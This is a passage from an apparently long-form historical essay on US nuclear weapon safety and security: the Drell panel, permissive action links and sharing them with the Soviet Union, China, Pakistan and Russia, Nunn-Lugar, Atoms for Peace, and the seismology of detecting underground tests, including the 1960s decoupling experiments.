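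The Drell panel was less comfortable with the choice. The warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, which contains a propellant that can detonate. If someone dropped the missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into several sides of a warhead. A safer propellant would have shortened the range by less than 4%. That seems a small loss, but the panel asked for a policy review because it did not yet have the data to say how likely such an accident was. It also noted that the handling danger would disappear if the Navy attached the warheads after loading the missile into the submarine, which would solve part of the problem without reducing the range.

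### The warning of 1974

In autumn 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, told the government in a letter that seven types of air-delivered weapon were not safe enough and that it should retire or modify them. At briefings, his staff showed a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. According to the National Security Archive, some defence officials reacted angrily because they saw the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Otherwise, the government mostly delayed acting.

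The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on ground alert, caused the most concern. If an aircraft caught fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashed into it, the missile's W69 warhead might spread plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that engineers had in 1973 identified ways to improve the stockpile, but the government had not begun modifying weapons until 1984. Improvements to old weapons competed for funding with production of new ones, which usually took priority. Officials also expected to replace the older weapons soon, which gave them a reason to put off spending on them, but the old weapons stayed in service when the replacements were late.

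The dispute became public in 1990. At a Senate hearing in May, Energy Department officials acknowledged safety problems in several types of warhead but said that all were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). In June the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, took the SRAM-A off alert bombers, and by the end of the year he had permanently banned loading the missile on bombers in peacetime. The ban came 16 years after Fowler's letter, although it required no new technology.

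The Drell panel issued its report that December. Faster computers had recently made it possible to simulate warhead accidents in three dimensions, and the simulations showed that the danger of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. The panel wanted enhanced nuclear detonation safety in every weapon, and fire-resistant pits and insensitive explosive in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. It also proposed independent "red teams" to look for dangers that the designers had missed. It said that in a dispute, a weapon should have to be proven safe, rather than assumed safe for lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

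Most of the concerns were then resolved without new nuclear designs. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s paper by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, credits retiring weapons and changing how they were handled. It reports that Drell no longer thought it worth redesigning the nuclear parts for safety, given the drawbacks for reliability, arms control and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The end of the Cold War had made it much easier to give up old weapons, so it is hard to say how quickly the government would have acted if the rivalry had continued.

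### When safeguards cause accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can make a complicated system more dangerous. Extra devices interact in ways nobody planned, and backups can hide faults or make people confident enough to take greater risks.

Thule was one of his main examples. The bomber that crashed there was part of a safeguard. It was circling near an American radar that watched for Soviet missiles, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether someone had attacked the base. If the aircraft had crashed into the radar, or one of its bombs had exploded nearby, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, and might well have taken this for the start of a war.

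An accident in South Dakota in December 1964 also fits Sagan's argument. During a security check at a missile silo, someone set off a small rocket by repeatedly removing and replacing a fuse. The rocket knocked loose a section containing a 1.2-megaton warhead, and the section fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. Sandia's investigators were particularly worried about the recovery, because static electricity from a careless lift might have caused a detonation. They concluded that experts from the laboratories should respond to any such accident, whether or not the Air Force asked for them.

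Safer designs may also have encouraged riskier deployment. When the nuclear material was kept in a separate capsule, a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion unless the crew had already inserted the capsule. Sealed weapons that were supposed to be one-point safe made it more acceptable to keep complete bombs on alert aircraft, some of which were in the air around the clock. A safety improvement that makes each accident ten times less likely to cause an explosion does not reduce the overall risk if it also leads commanders to deploy weapons in ways that cause ten times as many accidents.

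Enhanced nuclear detonation safety stands up fairly well to this objection. Cutting the chance from one in a hundred to one in a million is a 10,000-fold improvement, and no plausible change in deployment would produce 10,000 times as many accidents. The system is also fairly simple. Its barriers need no operator, and a weak link that fails when it shouldn't makes the weapon useless instead of dangerous. But the numbers assume that the strong links fail independently, which is the kind of assumption Sagan distrusts. They also cover only explosions caused by the weapon itself, and better switches would not have stopped the Thule bomber from causing a false alarm.

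Sagan's argument is more persuasive about organisations. The history from 1974 to 1990 supports him, because officials had a known solution and strong reasons not to admit they needed it. The Air Force had objected in a similar way to devices that keep a warhead from arming until it senses the conditions of flight. Sandia's engineers called these devices "goofproofers", and officers replied that the Air Force had no personnel who goofed off.

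### The objection to stockpile stewardship

The modern successor of this work is the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the United States has used since 1994 to keep its warheads safe, secure and reliable without nuclear test explosions. It relies on supercomputers, experiments on materials under extreme pressure, and powerful lasers that produce small fusion reactions. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) argues that the programme contributes to an arms race. The programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers, and its research and technology budget rose from $2 billion in 2019 to a requested $4.2 billion for 2026.

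They mainly argue that a test ban is supposed to limit what countries learn about nuclear explosions, while stewardship teaches the United States more than the explosions did. The same knowledge can support new weapon designs. The programme's 1994 strategy stated that nobody was designing new weapons, but in 2018 the government rejected a continuing policy of "no new nuclear capabilities". Other countries may respond in kind. China is building a laser fusion facility with an experimental bay about 50% larger than the American one, although such facilities also have civilian uses and China may have wanted one anyway.

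Prager and Córdova Carrizales also doubt that deterrence needs such precise reliability. The laboratories typically aim for 90% confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10% of its specified value. They argue that no enemy would attack because it thought thousands of American warheads might explode with slightly less than their specified yield. The W47 partly supports their view, since a large share of those warheads may have been duds and deterrence apparently still worked. But Soviet leaders don't seem to have known about the fault, and it is uncertain what they would have done if they had.

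Defenders of stewardship reply that it makes going without testing politically possible for the United States. When the Senate voted against ratifying the test ban treaty in 1999, one concern was whether stewardship could adequately replace tests. A much smaller programme would strengthen that doubt and might lead to new tests, which Prager and Córdova Carrizales agree would probably be worse than the present arrangement. They would prefer no testing and, in place of full stewardship, a smaller effort to keep the warheads safe and secure. That might well be the calmest arrangement if it lasted, but they don't show that a president who had lost confidence in the warheads would keep to it.

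They quote George Miller, a former director of Livermore, who said that nuclear tests had never been enough to certify the weapons and were often not the most important part of the process. They use this to argue that reliability did not depend on testing. Miller's statement also supports their opponents' case, because it implies that the laboratories have always needed a good deal of other science to judge whether a warhead works.

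How much safety work adds to weapons capability depends on which part of the warhead engineers work on. The electrical safety system is mostly outside the nuclear components, so, as Kidder explains, engineers can improve it without nuclear tests and without affecting how the warhead explodes. He thought that fully separating the plutonium from the explosive would have required a very large number of tests. A reduced programme could therefore maintain strong links and weak links with little risk of helping anyone design new weapons. Detailed simulations of nuclear explosions would be harder to give up because, although they are useful to weapon designers, they also revealed the hidden accident risks that the Drell panel reported in 1990.

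## Sharing locks and safety methods with rivals

Strong links and weak links protect a warhead against accidents, but they do little to stop a soldier or thief who has the weapon and knows how to arm it. To address that danger, American engineers developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Almost every government wants its rivals' warheads to stay under control, so if rivals can both benefit from protective knowledge, they should be able to share locks.

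### How a PAL works

Unlike a storeroom lock, a PAL is part of the weapon, which will not arm until someone enters the right code. Senior commanders can keep the code far from the base, so the soldiers guarding the weapon can't use it on their own.

A thief who tried one code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock disables the weapon after ten wrong guesses, his chance of guessing it is 1 in 100,000. He would do better to bypass the lock, so designers try to make that very difficult. research!rsc's *Permissive Access Links* (2008) quotes a talk by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in which a weapons designer compares bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

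### Kennedy's order

The United States first wanted locks for its weapons in Europe, some of which it had assigned to allied forces for use in a war. American law required Americans to keep control of those weapons until the president released them. In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist touring bases with members of Congress, saw allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs on board, guarded by one young American sentry who could hardly have stopped a determined ally.

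President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements complied with the law, according to the National Security Archive. He and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, stopped sending weapons to the European allies until there were plans to fit locks.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and the advice he received from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

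- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it

The last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tampered with the lock, and that needed more research.

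Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, would have locked only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft that were on alert. The most extensive covered all the weapons the United States had sent to NATO commands, including those for its own forces. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose this option on 6 June 1962.

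Some of the first equipment was makeshift. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, but for short-range missiles and artillery shells, soldiers would keep an essential plug in a self-destructing safe. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, even though troops might carry it close to the front.

Wiesner did not think the locks would make the weapons less reliable, because the devices were simple. In an emergency, commanders could give the code to the American custodian in the field. He would then be as ready to fire as before, but the lock would no longer restrain him.

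In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the programme precedence over most other government work, but in 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that several types of battlefield weapon still had no PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the launch code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros and that crews had to check that it hadn't been changed. The Air Force replied that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. This doesn't quite contradict Blair, because the code could have stayed at zeros for years without anyone using it to enable a missile.

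### Telling the Soviet Union

American officials wanted Soviet leaders to know about the locks for two reasons. The Soviet Union feared that West German forces might gain control of American weapons, and a lock that needed an American code offered some reassurance. Soviet engineers might also copy the idea, which would make an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan.

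President Kennedy ordered the locks four months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, though the political scientist Graham Allison, quoted by Harvard Kennedy School, places them among the measures that followed it. Allison also credits the economist Thomas Schelling with much of the theory of how deadly enemies could cooperate to limit their competition. The disclosure of PALs is a good example of that theory in use.

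Schelling said that once you had the concept of a coded lock, a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes. Soviet engineers could therefore build their own version without American parts, so they didn't have to trust the Americans, and the Americans revealed almost nothing about their warheads. The Soviet Union later adopted coded locks, though it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed.

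### Four American decisions

The United States has shared more advanced methods less freely. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why a country would withhold safety and security technology when an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere endangers everyone. Earlier explanations focused on the donor's motives, such as fear of encouraging the spread of nuclear weapons or of a political backlash at home. Ding argues that the technology also matters.

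A simple device needs little explanation, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers gain from experience and find hard to write down. Specialists from both countries can pass it on without giving away secrets only if they work together closely enough to trust one another. Ding tests this argument on four American decisions, using archives and interviews with people who took part.

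| Country | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. The United States helped its main enemy during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War, but withheld complex methods from Pakistan even after 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

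The Russian case fits Ding's argument best. In December 1994 the American and Russian governments agreed that their weapons laboratories would exchange methods for keeping warheads safe and secure. One project was an automated Russian system that tracked the location and condition of warheads across a group of sites. The system connected directly to the weapons, so in advising on it the Americans could easily have revealed how their own weapons worked. They often avoided this by telling the Russians which approaches would fail, without saying what they had done. Such advice requires understanding a colleague's problem from a partial description, which takes a good deal of shared experience, and the scientists had gained that on earlier projects. The laboratories also worked on measurements that would not reveal design secrets. The agreement lapsed in 2005 because of diplomatic disputes and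 rising costs.

Chinese scientists wanted similar help. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist who visited Chinese nuclear sites, said that in the early 1990s the Chinese asked about older types of PAL, which the United States had probably stopped using. The American government never provided them. Officials were unsure how to discuss current locks without revealing too much about the weapons, and the two countries' scientists had little experience of working together. Clyde Layne of Sandia recalled that some Chinese scientists had confused PALs with a different security technology.

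American and Chinese laboratories cooperated from 1994 on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. By 1998 they had tested equipment together and were planning to install some at a Chinese fuel plant. The next year a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of using such exchanges to steal weapon designs. Academic reviewers found that the evidence did not support many of the report's claims, but the exchanges stopped.

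Ding's explanation doesn't easily account for the American refusal of China's request for older locks. If the basic idea was simple enough for the Soviet Union to use after a speech, American scientists could have explained it to China without years of close work. Politics seems a more likely reason. The Chinese government had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and few American officials would have wanted to defend giving it nuclear technology, however old.

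Governments also decide whether specialists may meet, so trust between scientists is partly a result of political will. One country received complex help and two did not, which is too few cases to fully separate the effects of trust from those of political will. But Ding's argument explains why a willing government may still be unable to help quickly. Complex assistance requires working relationships that take several years to build, and if a crisis makes a rival's arsenal look insecure, it will be too late to start building them.

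### France and Pakistan

The public evidence on France is less complete. In 1971 John Morse, who had been responsible for European affairs at the Defense Department, found it hard to understand why the United States had not done more with France on weapon safety. He thought it should always work on safety with interested allies, and sometimes even with potential enemies. That year the Nixon administration approved safety talks with France and limited help for French missiles.

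The political scientist Richard Ullman disclosed much of this cooperation in 1989. He wrote that American scientists had used "negative guidance", in which they listened to French plans and said when the French were on the wrong track. The method avoided handing over designs, which American law restricted. But Ullman reported that the French also received help making warheads smaller, which is capability research. Scientists who had a discreet way of discussing warheads could use it for much more than safety.

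Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might steal one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its weapons and nuclear material. The help included helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material and training for guards. American officials debated whether to offer permissive action links (PALs) but did not share them, and Pakistan said it had developed its own system of codes.

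This division roughly fits Ding's argument. Supplying fences or goggles doesn't require knowing what is inside the warhead, so Pakistan could accept them without revealing its designs. Outsiders still know little about how well Pakistan used the equipment, because it would not let Americans inspect the most sensitive sites.

### Securing the Soviet arsenal

The largest programme of this kind began when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its nuclear weapons were spread over several republics, and the break-up could have made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus new nuclear states. The central government's guards and accounting methods had relied on closed borders and a strong secret police, and both were disappearing.

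In the autumn of 1991 Ashton Carter and Steven Miller of Harvard wrote a short report on the danger from Soviet nuclear weapons and hurried it to Congress. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar took up the issue, and their bill became law that December. The programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. According to Harvard Kennedy School, it committed $400 million a year, which would come to $8 billion over 20 years.

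The school cites an American scorecard that credits the programme with eliminating more than 7,000 warheads and destroying several thousand missiles, silos and mobile launchers. The school also says 22,000 Soviet nuclear scientists moved to civilian jobs, which gave them less reason to sell their knowledge. Harvard has an interest in a favourable account because its staff helped start the programme. The official scorecards usually described the warheads as "deactivated", which could mean that Russia had removed them from missiles without taking them apart. Destroyed silos and launchers are firmer evidence because inspectors and satellites could see them.

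By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. Nunn-Lugar money made this easier, but it was not the only reason, since Ukraine also received security assurances and nuclear fuel.

Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed a related deal. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Neither country had to trust the other much, because diluted uranium can't be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it again.

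Critics objected that American money for dismantling old weapons allowed Russia to spend its own on new ones. This was probably true to some extent, especially for missiles that Russia had already agreed by treaty to destroy. The objection is weaker for guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, when Russia could barely pay its guards and might well have left the work undone. Russia ended most of the joint security work at the end of 2014, after relations collapsed over Ukraine. Many sites had better protection by then, but the United States could no longer check whether Russia was maintaining it.

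### Reasons to refuse help

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. China and France meet this definition, so the promise did not prevent the United States from sharing locks with them. Pakistan and India count as non-nuclear-weapon states, even though both have nuclear arsenals.

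It is debatable whether the rule forbids giving Pakistan a PAL. A lock doesn't help anyone produce plutonium or make a bigger explosion. But it would be a working part of a nuclear weapon, and installing it properly might require advice on the weapon's design. Providing fences and guard training is much easier to justify, which may be one reason the United States concentrated on them.

The recipient may also fear that a foreign lock contains a hidden means of disabling the weapon, as Pakistani officers suspected. In 2007 a member of a cryptography mailing list proposed an open-source PAL, whose design anybody could examine. Bellovin (2007), in *Open-source PAL*, replied that he didn't think it would be fruitful. An open design would make it harder to hide such a mechanism in the lock, but the recipient would still have to connect the lock to a secret warhead, and would need expert help most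 for that step.

A recipient can refuse help to protect its own secrets, even when the donor is willing. In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint seismic experiment near Chinese nuclear sites, and the Chinese institute declined, apparently because the results might have revealed the power of China's past tests.

Help might also reward countries for building nuclear weapons. Ding describes the fear that it would signal approval and encourage other governments to follow. Suppose that help cuts the yearly chance of an unauthorised explosion in one country from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that each additional nuclear-armed country would add one percentage point to the world's yearly risk of a nuclear explosion. On these invented figures, help does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of another country getting the bomb by more than ten percentage points. That seems unlikely, since no government would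 build a bomb just to get a free lock. If the safety benefit were ten times smaller, an increase of one percentage point would cancel it.

A more serious concern is that locks could lead the recipient to take new risks. By most accounts, Pakistan has usually kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. A general who trusted his locks might be more willing to keep complete weapons with troops near the border, where an enemy could overrun them or a false alarm could lead to their use. A donor could reduce this danger by first offering to help guard weapons in storage. Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, thought the United States should share PALs anyway: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said, in a remark that Ding quotes.

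### Atoms for Peace

People who distrust nuclear assistance often point to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations in December 1953. He hoped to turn nuclear material and expertise to civilian use under an international agency. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for promises not to use them for weapons. At a large conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists also published much about extracting plutonium.

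India is the strongest evidence that this kind of help spread the bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, the United States agreed to supply heavy water for it, and American laboratories trained Indian scientists. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept regular inspections. It used the reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 would have classed such a reactor as dangerous and put it under international ownership.

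In a 2009 statistical study, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. But a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, so some of the link may run the other way. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this, which is hard when governments hide their intentions. In 2017 Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He suggested that such programmes attract more scrutiny and make the country more vulnerable to sanctions. His result is about power programmes, however, not research reactors like the one India relied on.

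Several other countries got their most important help elsewhere. France secretly built Israel's main reactor, and A. Q. Khan took the designs for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges from a company in the Netherlands. Atoms for Peace may have slowed the spread of weapons in some places, because countries that accepted reactors often also accepted inspectors. Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the mid-1970s, but there are only nine now. Joseph Nye, who ran American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, partly credited that policy for the low number.

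The charge against Atoms for Peace is therefore convincing for India but uncertain as a general rule. It is also a poor argument against sharing locks, because a reactor can produce plutonium, the hardest part of a bomb to get, whereas a PAL does not supply anything a weapons programme lacks.

Some of the exported fuel was highly enriched uranium, and governments later paid to recover it. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which grew out of Nunn-Lugar, secured or removed more than four tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium worldwide and helped research reactors switch to fuel unsuitable for bombs. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, the United States alone spent up to $500 million a year on this work for more than a decade.

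## Detecting nuclear tests

When the nuclear powers began negotiating a ban on test explosions in 1958, nobody knew how reliably underground tests could be detected. The United States then paid for a large research programme to find out, which makes the test ban a good case for studying whether protective research makes agreement possible. A ban would have slowed capability research and, like the 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen test, looked easier to verify than the 1946 plans.

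### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Fear of fallout led to public pressure for a ban. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The American and Soviet governments disagreed, as they had in 1946, about whether controls should come before a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not settle a political question, but in May 1958 he accepted Eisenhower's proposal for technical talks.

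Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans, using sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deeply buried explosion keeps its debris underground, so only seismic waves (vibrations travelling through the earth) can reveal it. The scientists had records of just one such nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

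*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the rival networks that the delegations considered. The Soviet scientists wanted 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan, but 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious event, while the Soviet government wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

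The agreement on the network didn't last long. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests, several of them underground, and in January its negotiators told the Soviet delegation that detection would be harder than the experts had thought. The proposed network would now reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would resemble five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

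### Two readings of the same data

Soviet and American scientists argued over the new measurements in Geneva at the end of 1959. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that every Soviet scientist thought the network would work well, while every American stressed its limits, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who strongly supported a ban.

They couldn't agree on which records to count. Seismic waves are weak at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer deep in the earth spreads them out. The Soviet scientists left out records from this "shadow zone", while the Americans included them and so got a lower average magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each whole step means waves ten times as large. If M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, the two delegations' formulas and two later ones are:

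| | Formula | Magnitude of 1 kiloton |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959 | M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959 | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 |
| Nevada, measured later | M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 |
| Eastern Kazakhstan, measured later | M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 |

The two sides differed by about half a magnitude, which greatly affected the expected number of false alarms. The Americans thought 25,000 earthquakes a year were as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists thought 3,000. For Nevada, the truth was almost exactly halfway between the two positions. But tests in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, produced stronger signals than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. The Americans had based their estimates on Nevada, where tests are particularly hard to detect because the rock deep underground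 is unusually hot and absorbs seismic waves.

Barth found no evidence that either delegation was arguing in bad faith. With so few measurements, a scientist could honestly choose the interpretation that suited his government.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1958 the experts relied on whether the ground first moved up or down to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should drop first at some stations. But the first movement is often so small that background vibration hides it.

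A better method compares the magnitude of body waves, which travel through the earth's interior, with that of surface waves, which travel along the top. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with the same body-wave magnitude. One American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while a comparable earthquake would have reached about 6.1. In a comparison of Nevada explosions and earthquakes, the average difference was 0.8, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times as large.

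An event's location helps seismologists tell earthquakes from nuclear tests. About 90% of seismic events of magnitude 4.5 or more are either over 30 kilometres deep, far below any practical drill hole, or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. Seismologists can use the wave comparison for the rest. Researchers published the first strong evidence that the comparison works in 1963, too late to affect that year's negotiations.

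To estimate the yield, they average the magnitudes from many stations and apply a formula for the region. In the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan, one kiloton gives:

4.45 + 0.75 × log 1 = 4.45, or about 4.5

Ten kilotons gives 5.2.

### The big hole

In 1958, at Edward Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation worked out how to hide an underground test. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, so the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. Albert Latter, one of the physicists, calculated that it could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300.

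Experiments later found a reduction closer to seventy-fold, which lowers the magnitude by log 70, or about 1.85. The one-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would then register at magnitude 2.6.

The theory gave opponents of a ban a powerful argument, because the detection network might be useless against a country determined to cheat. If the factor was 300, a country could hide an explosion 20 times as large as the one at Hiroshima. The Soviet delegation at first refused to discuss the idea, and one of its scientists suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Bethe helped Latter present the theory, although it weakened the case for the ban he wanted. He recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

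The first trials used conventional explosives. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes Project Cowboy, which compared eight shots in two spherical cavities in a salt dome with nine shots packed into the salt. The cavities did weaken the signal, though by a factor of less than 300. A nuclear trial took much longer because digging was difficult. In 1962 officials planned a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

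The United States eventually used a nuclear explosion to make the hole. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* (2022), the Salmon test of October 1964 set off a 5.3-kiloton explosion 2,710 feet underground in a salt dome, which left a cavity. In December 1966, the Sterling test set off a 380-ton explosion inside it. USGS's *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) compares Sterling's signals with those from Salmon and from a small conventional explosion nearby. Sterling's waves were roughly one-seventieth as large as those expected from the same explosion packed tightly in salt.

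Decoupling therefore works, but it needs a large cavity. According to *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, reducing the seismic signal of a one-kiloton explosion by a factor of nearly 200 requires a radius of more than 40 metres, and halving the radius cuts that factor to about a quarter. The required radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so to hide 300 kilotons, a country would need a cavity over 500 metres across and would have to dispose of some 80 million cubic metres of salt secretly. Hiding one kiloton is much more plausible. A country might also reuse a cavity from an old test, as the Soviet Union did at Azgir in 1976.

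### Project Vela

In March 1959 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner told the American government that better seismology could remove much of the doubt about detecting underground tests. It thought that setting off a bomb in a cavity would reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. It also suggested putting 100 seismometers at each control post instead of 10, and filling the gaps in earthquake regions with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart.

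American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel proposed about $18 million a year for research and new instruments, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The Defense Department began Project Vela that September. Vela Uniform covered underground tests, while other parts of the project developed satellites and ground instruments to watch the atmosphere and space. Bates reports in *Vela Uniform* that spending on the underground part rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next.

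Within three years, researchers had found that placing seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio five to ten times. They had also lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

Vela also paid for a worldwide network of seismographs. The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* reports that the network originally had 123 stations and that Vela had contributed about $9 million by 1967. American and foreign institutions together added roughly $9 million more. Every station had the same calibrated instruments, and a central office copied the records for anyone who wanted them.

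With these records, seismologists could plot earthquakes precisely enough to see the narrow belts that mark the edges of the earth's moving plates. They could also work out more reliably which way the rock had slipped, as inconsistencies in these calculations fell from about 20% to less than 1%. The results provided much of the seismological evidence for plate tectonics.

*Seismograph diplomacy* reports, however, that the United States presented the network to host countries as basic science and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. The Defense Department lost interest once the network was running. Maintenance suffered after the department stopped paying, and by the mid-1970s nobody had visited three-quarters of the stations for five years.

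Research on detecting tests carried some risk of aiding weapons research. Vela's planners wanted to set off small nuclear explosions to study detection, and the Soviet government protested that the Americans could use them to develop weapons. The concern had some basis, since the Defense Department planned to add instruments for studying weapons effects. Seismometers were much safer, because their owners could learn a good deal from them about other countries' explosions but very little about how to build a bomb.

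### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The new research led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. In 1961 it wanted twenty a year on Soviet territory, and by the end of 1962 it was willing to accept eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three because he regarded inspectors as potential spies. The two sides also discussed sealed automatic stations, nicknamed "black boxes". The Americans thought seven in the Soviet Union might be enough, and the Soviet government would accept three.

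The collapse of an informal halt to testing had made compromise harder. The nuclear powers had observed the halt from late 1958, though France ignored it in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a huge series that it had obviously been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. Better seismometers could not have given warning, because they detect a test only after it happens.

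Even if the two leaders had agreed on a number, Kennedy would probably have lacked the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate. At hearings in March 1963, Romney said the proposed system could detect most tests down to one kiloton in granite, but only down to 20 kilotons in loose soil. He also said that testing in a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200.

In July Khrushchev agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without insisting on an end to underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force that October. It has no verification provisions, because each government expected to monitor the others with its own instruments.

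Kennedy won military support for the treaty by promising the Joint Chiefs of Staff an extensive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed weapons development. Glenn Seaborg, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Kennedy's promises had done great harm to the cause of disarmament.

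### The 150-kiloton limit

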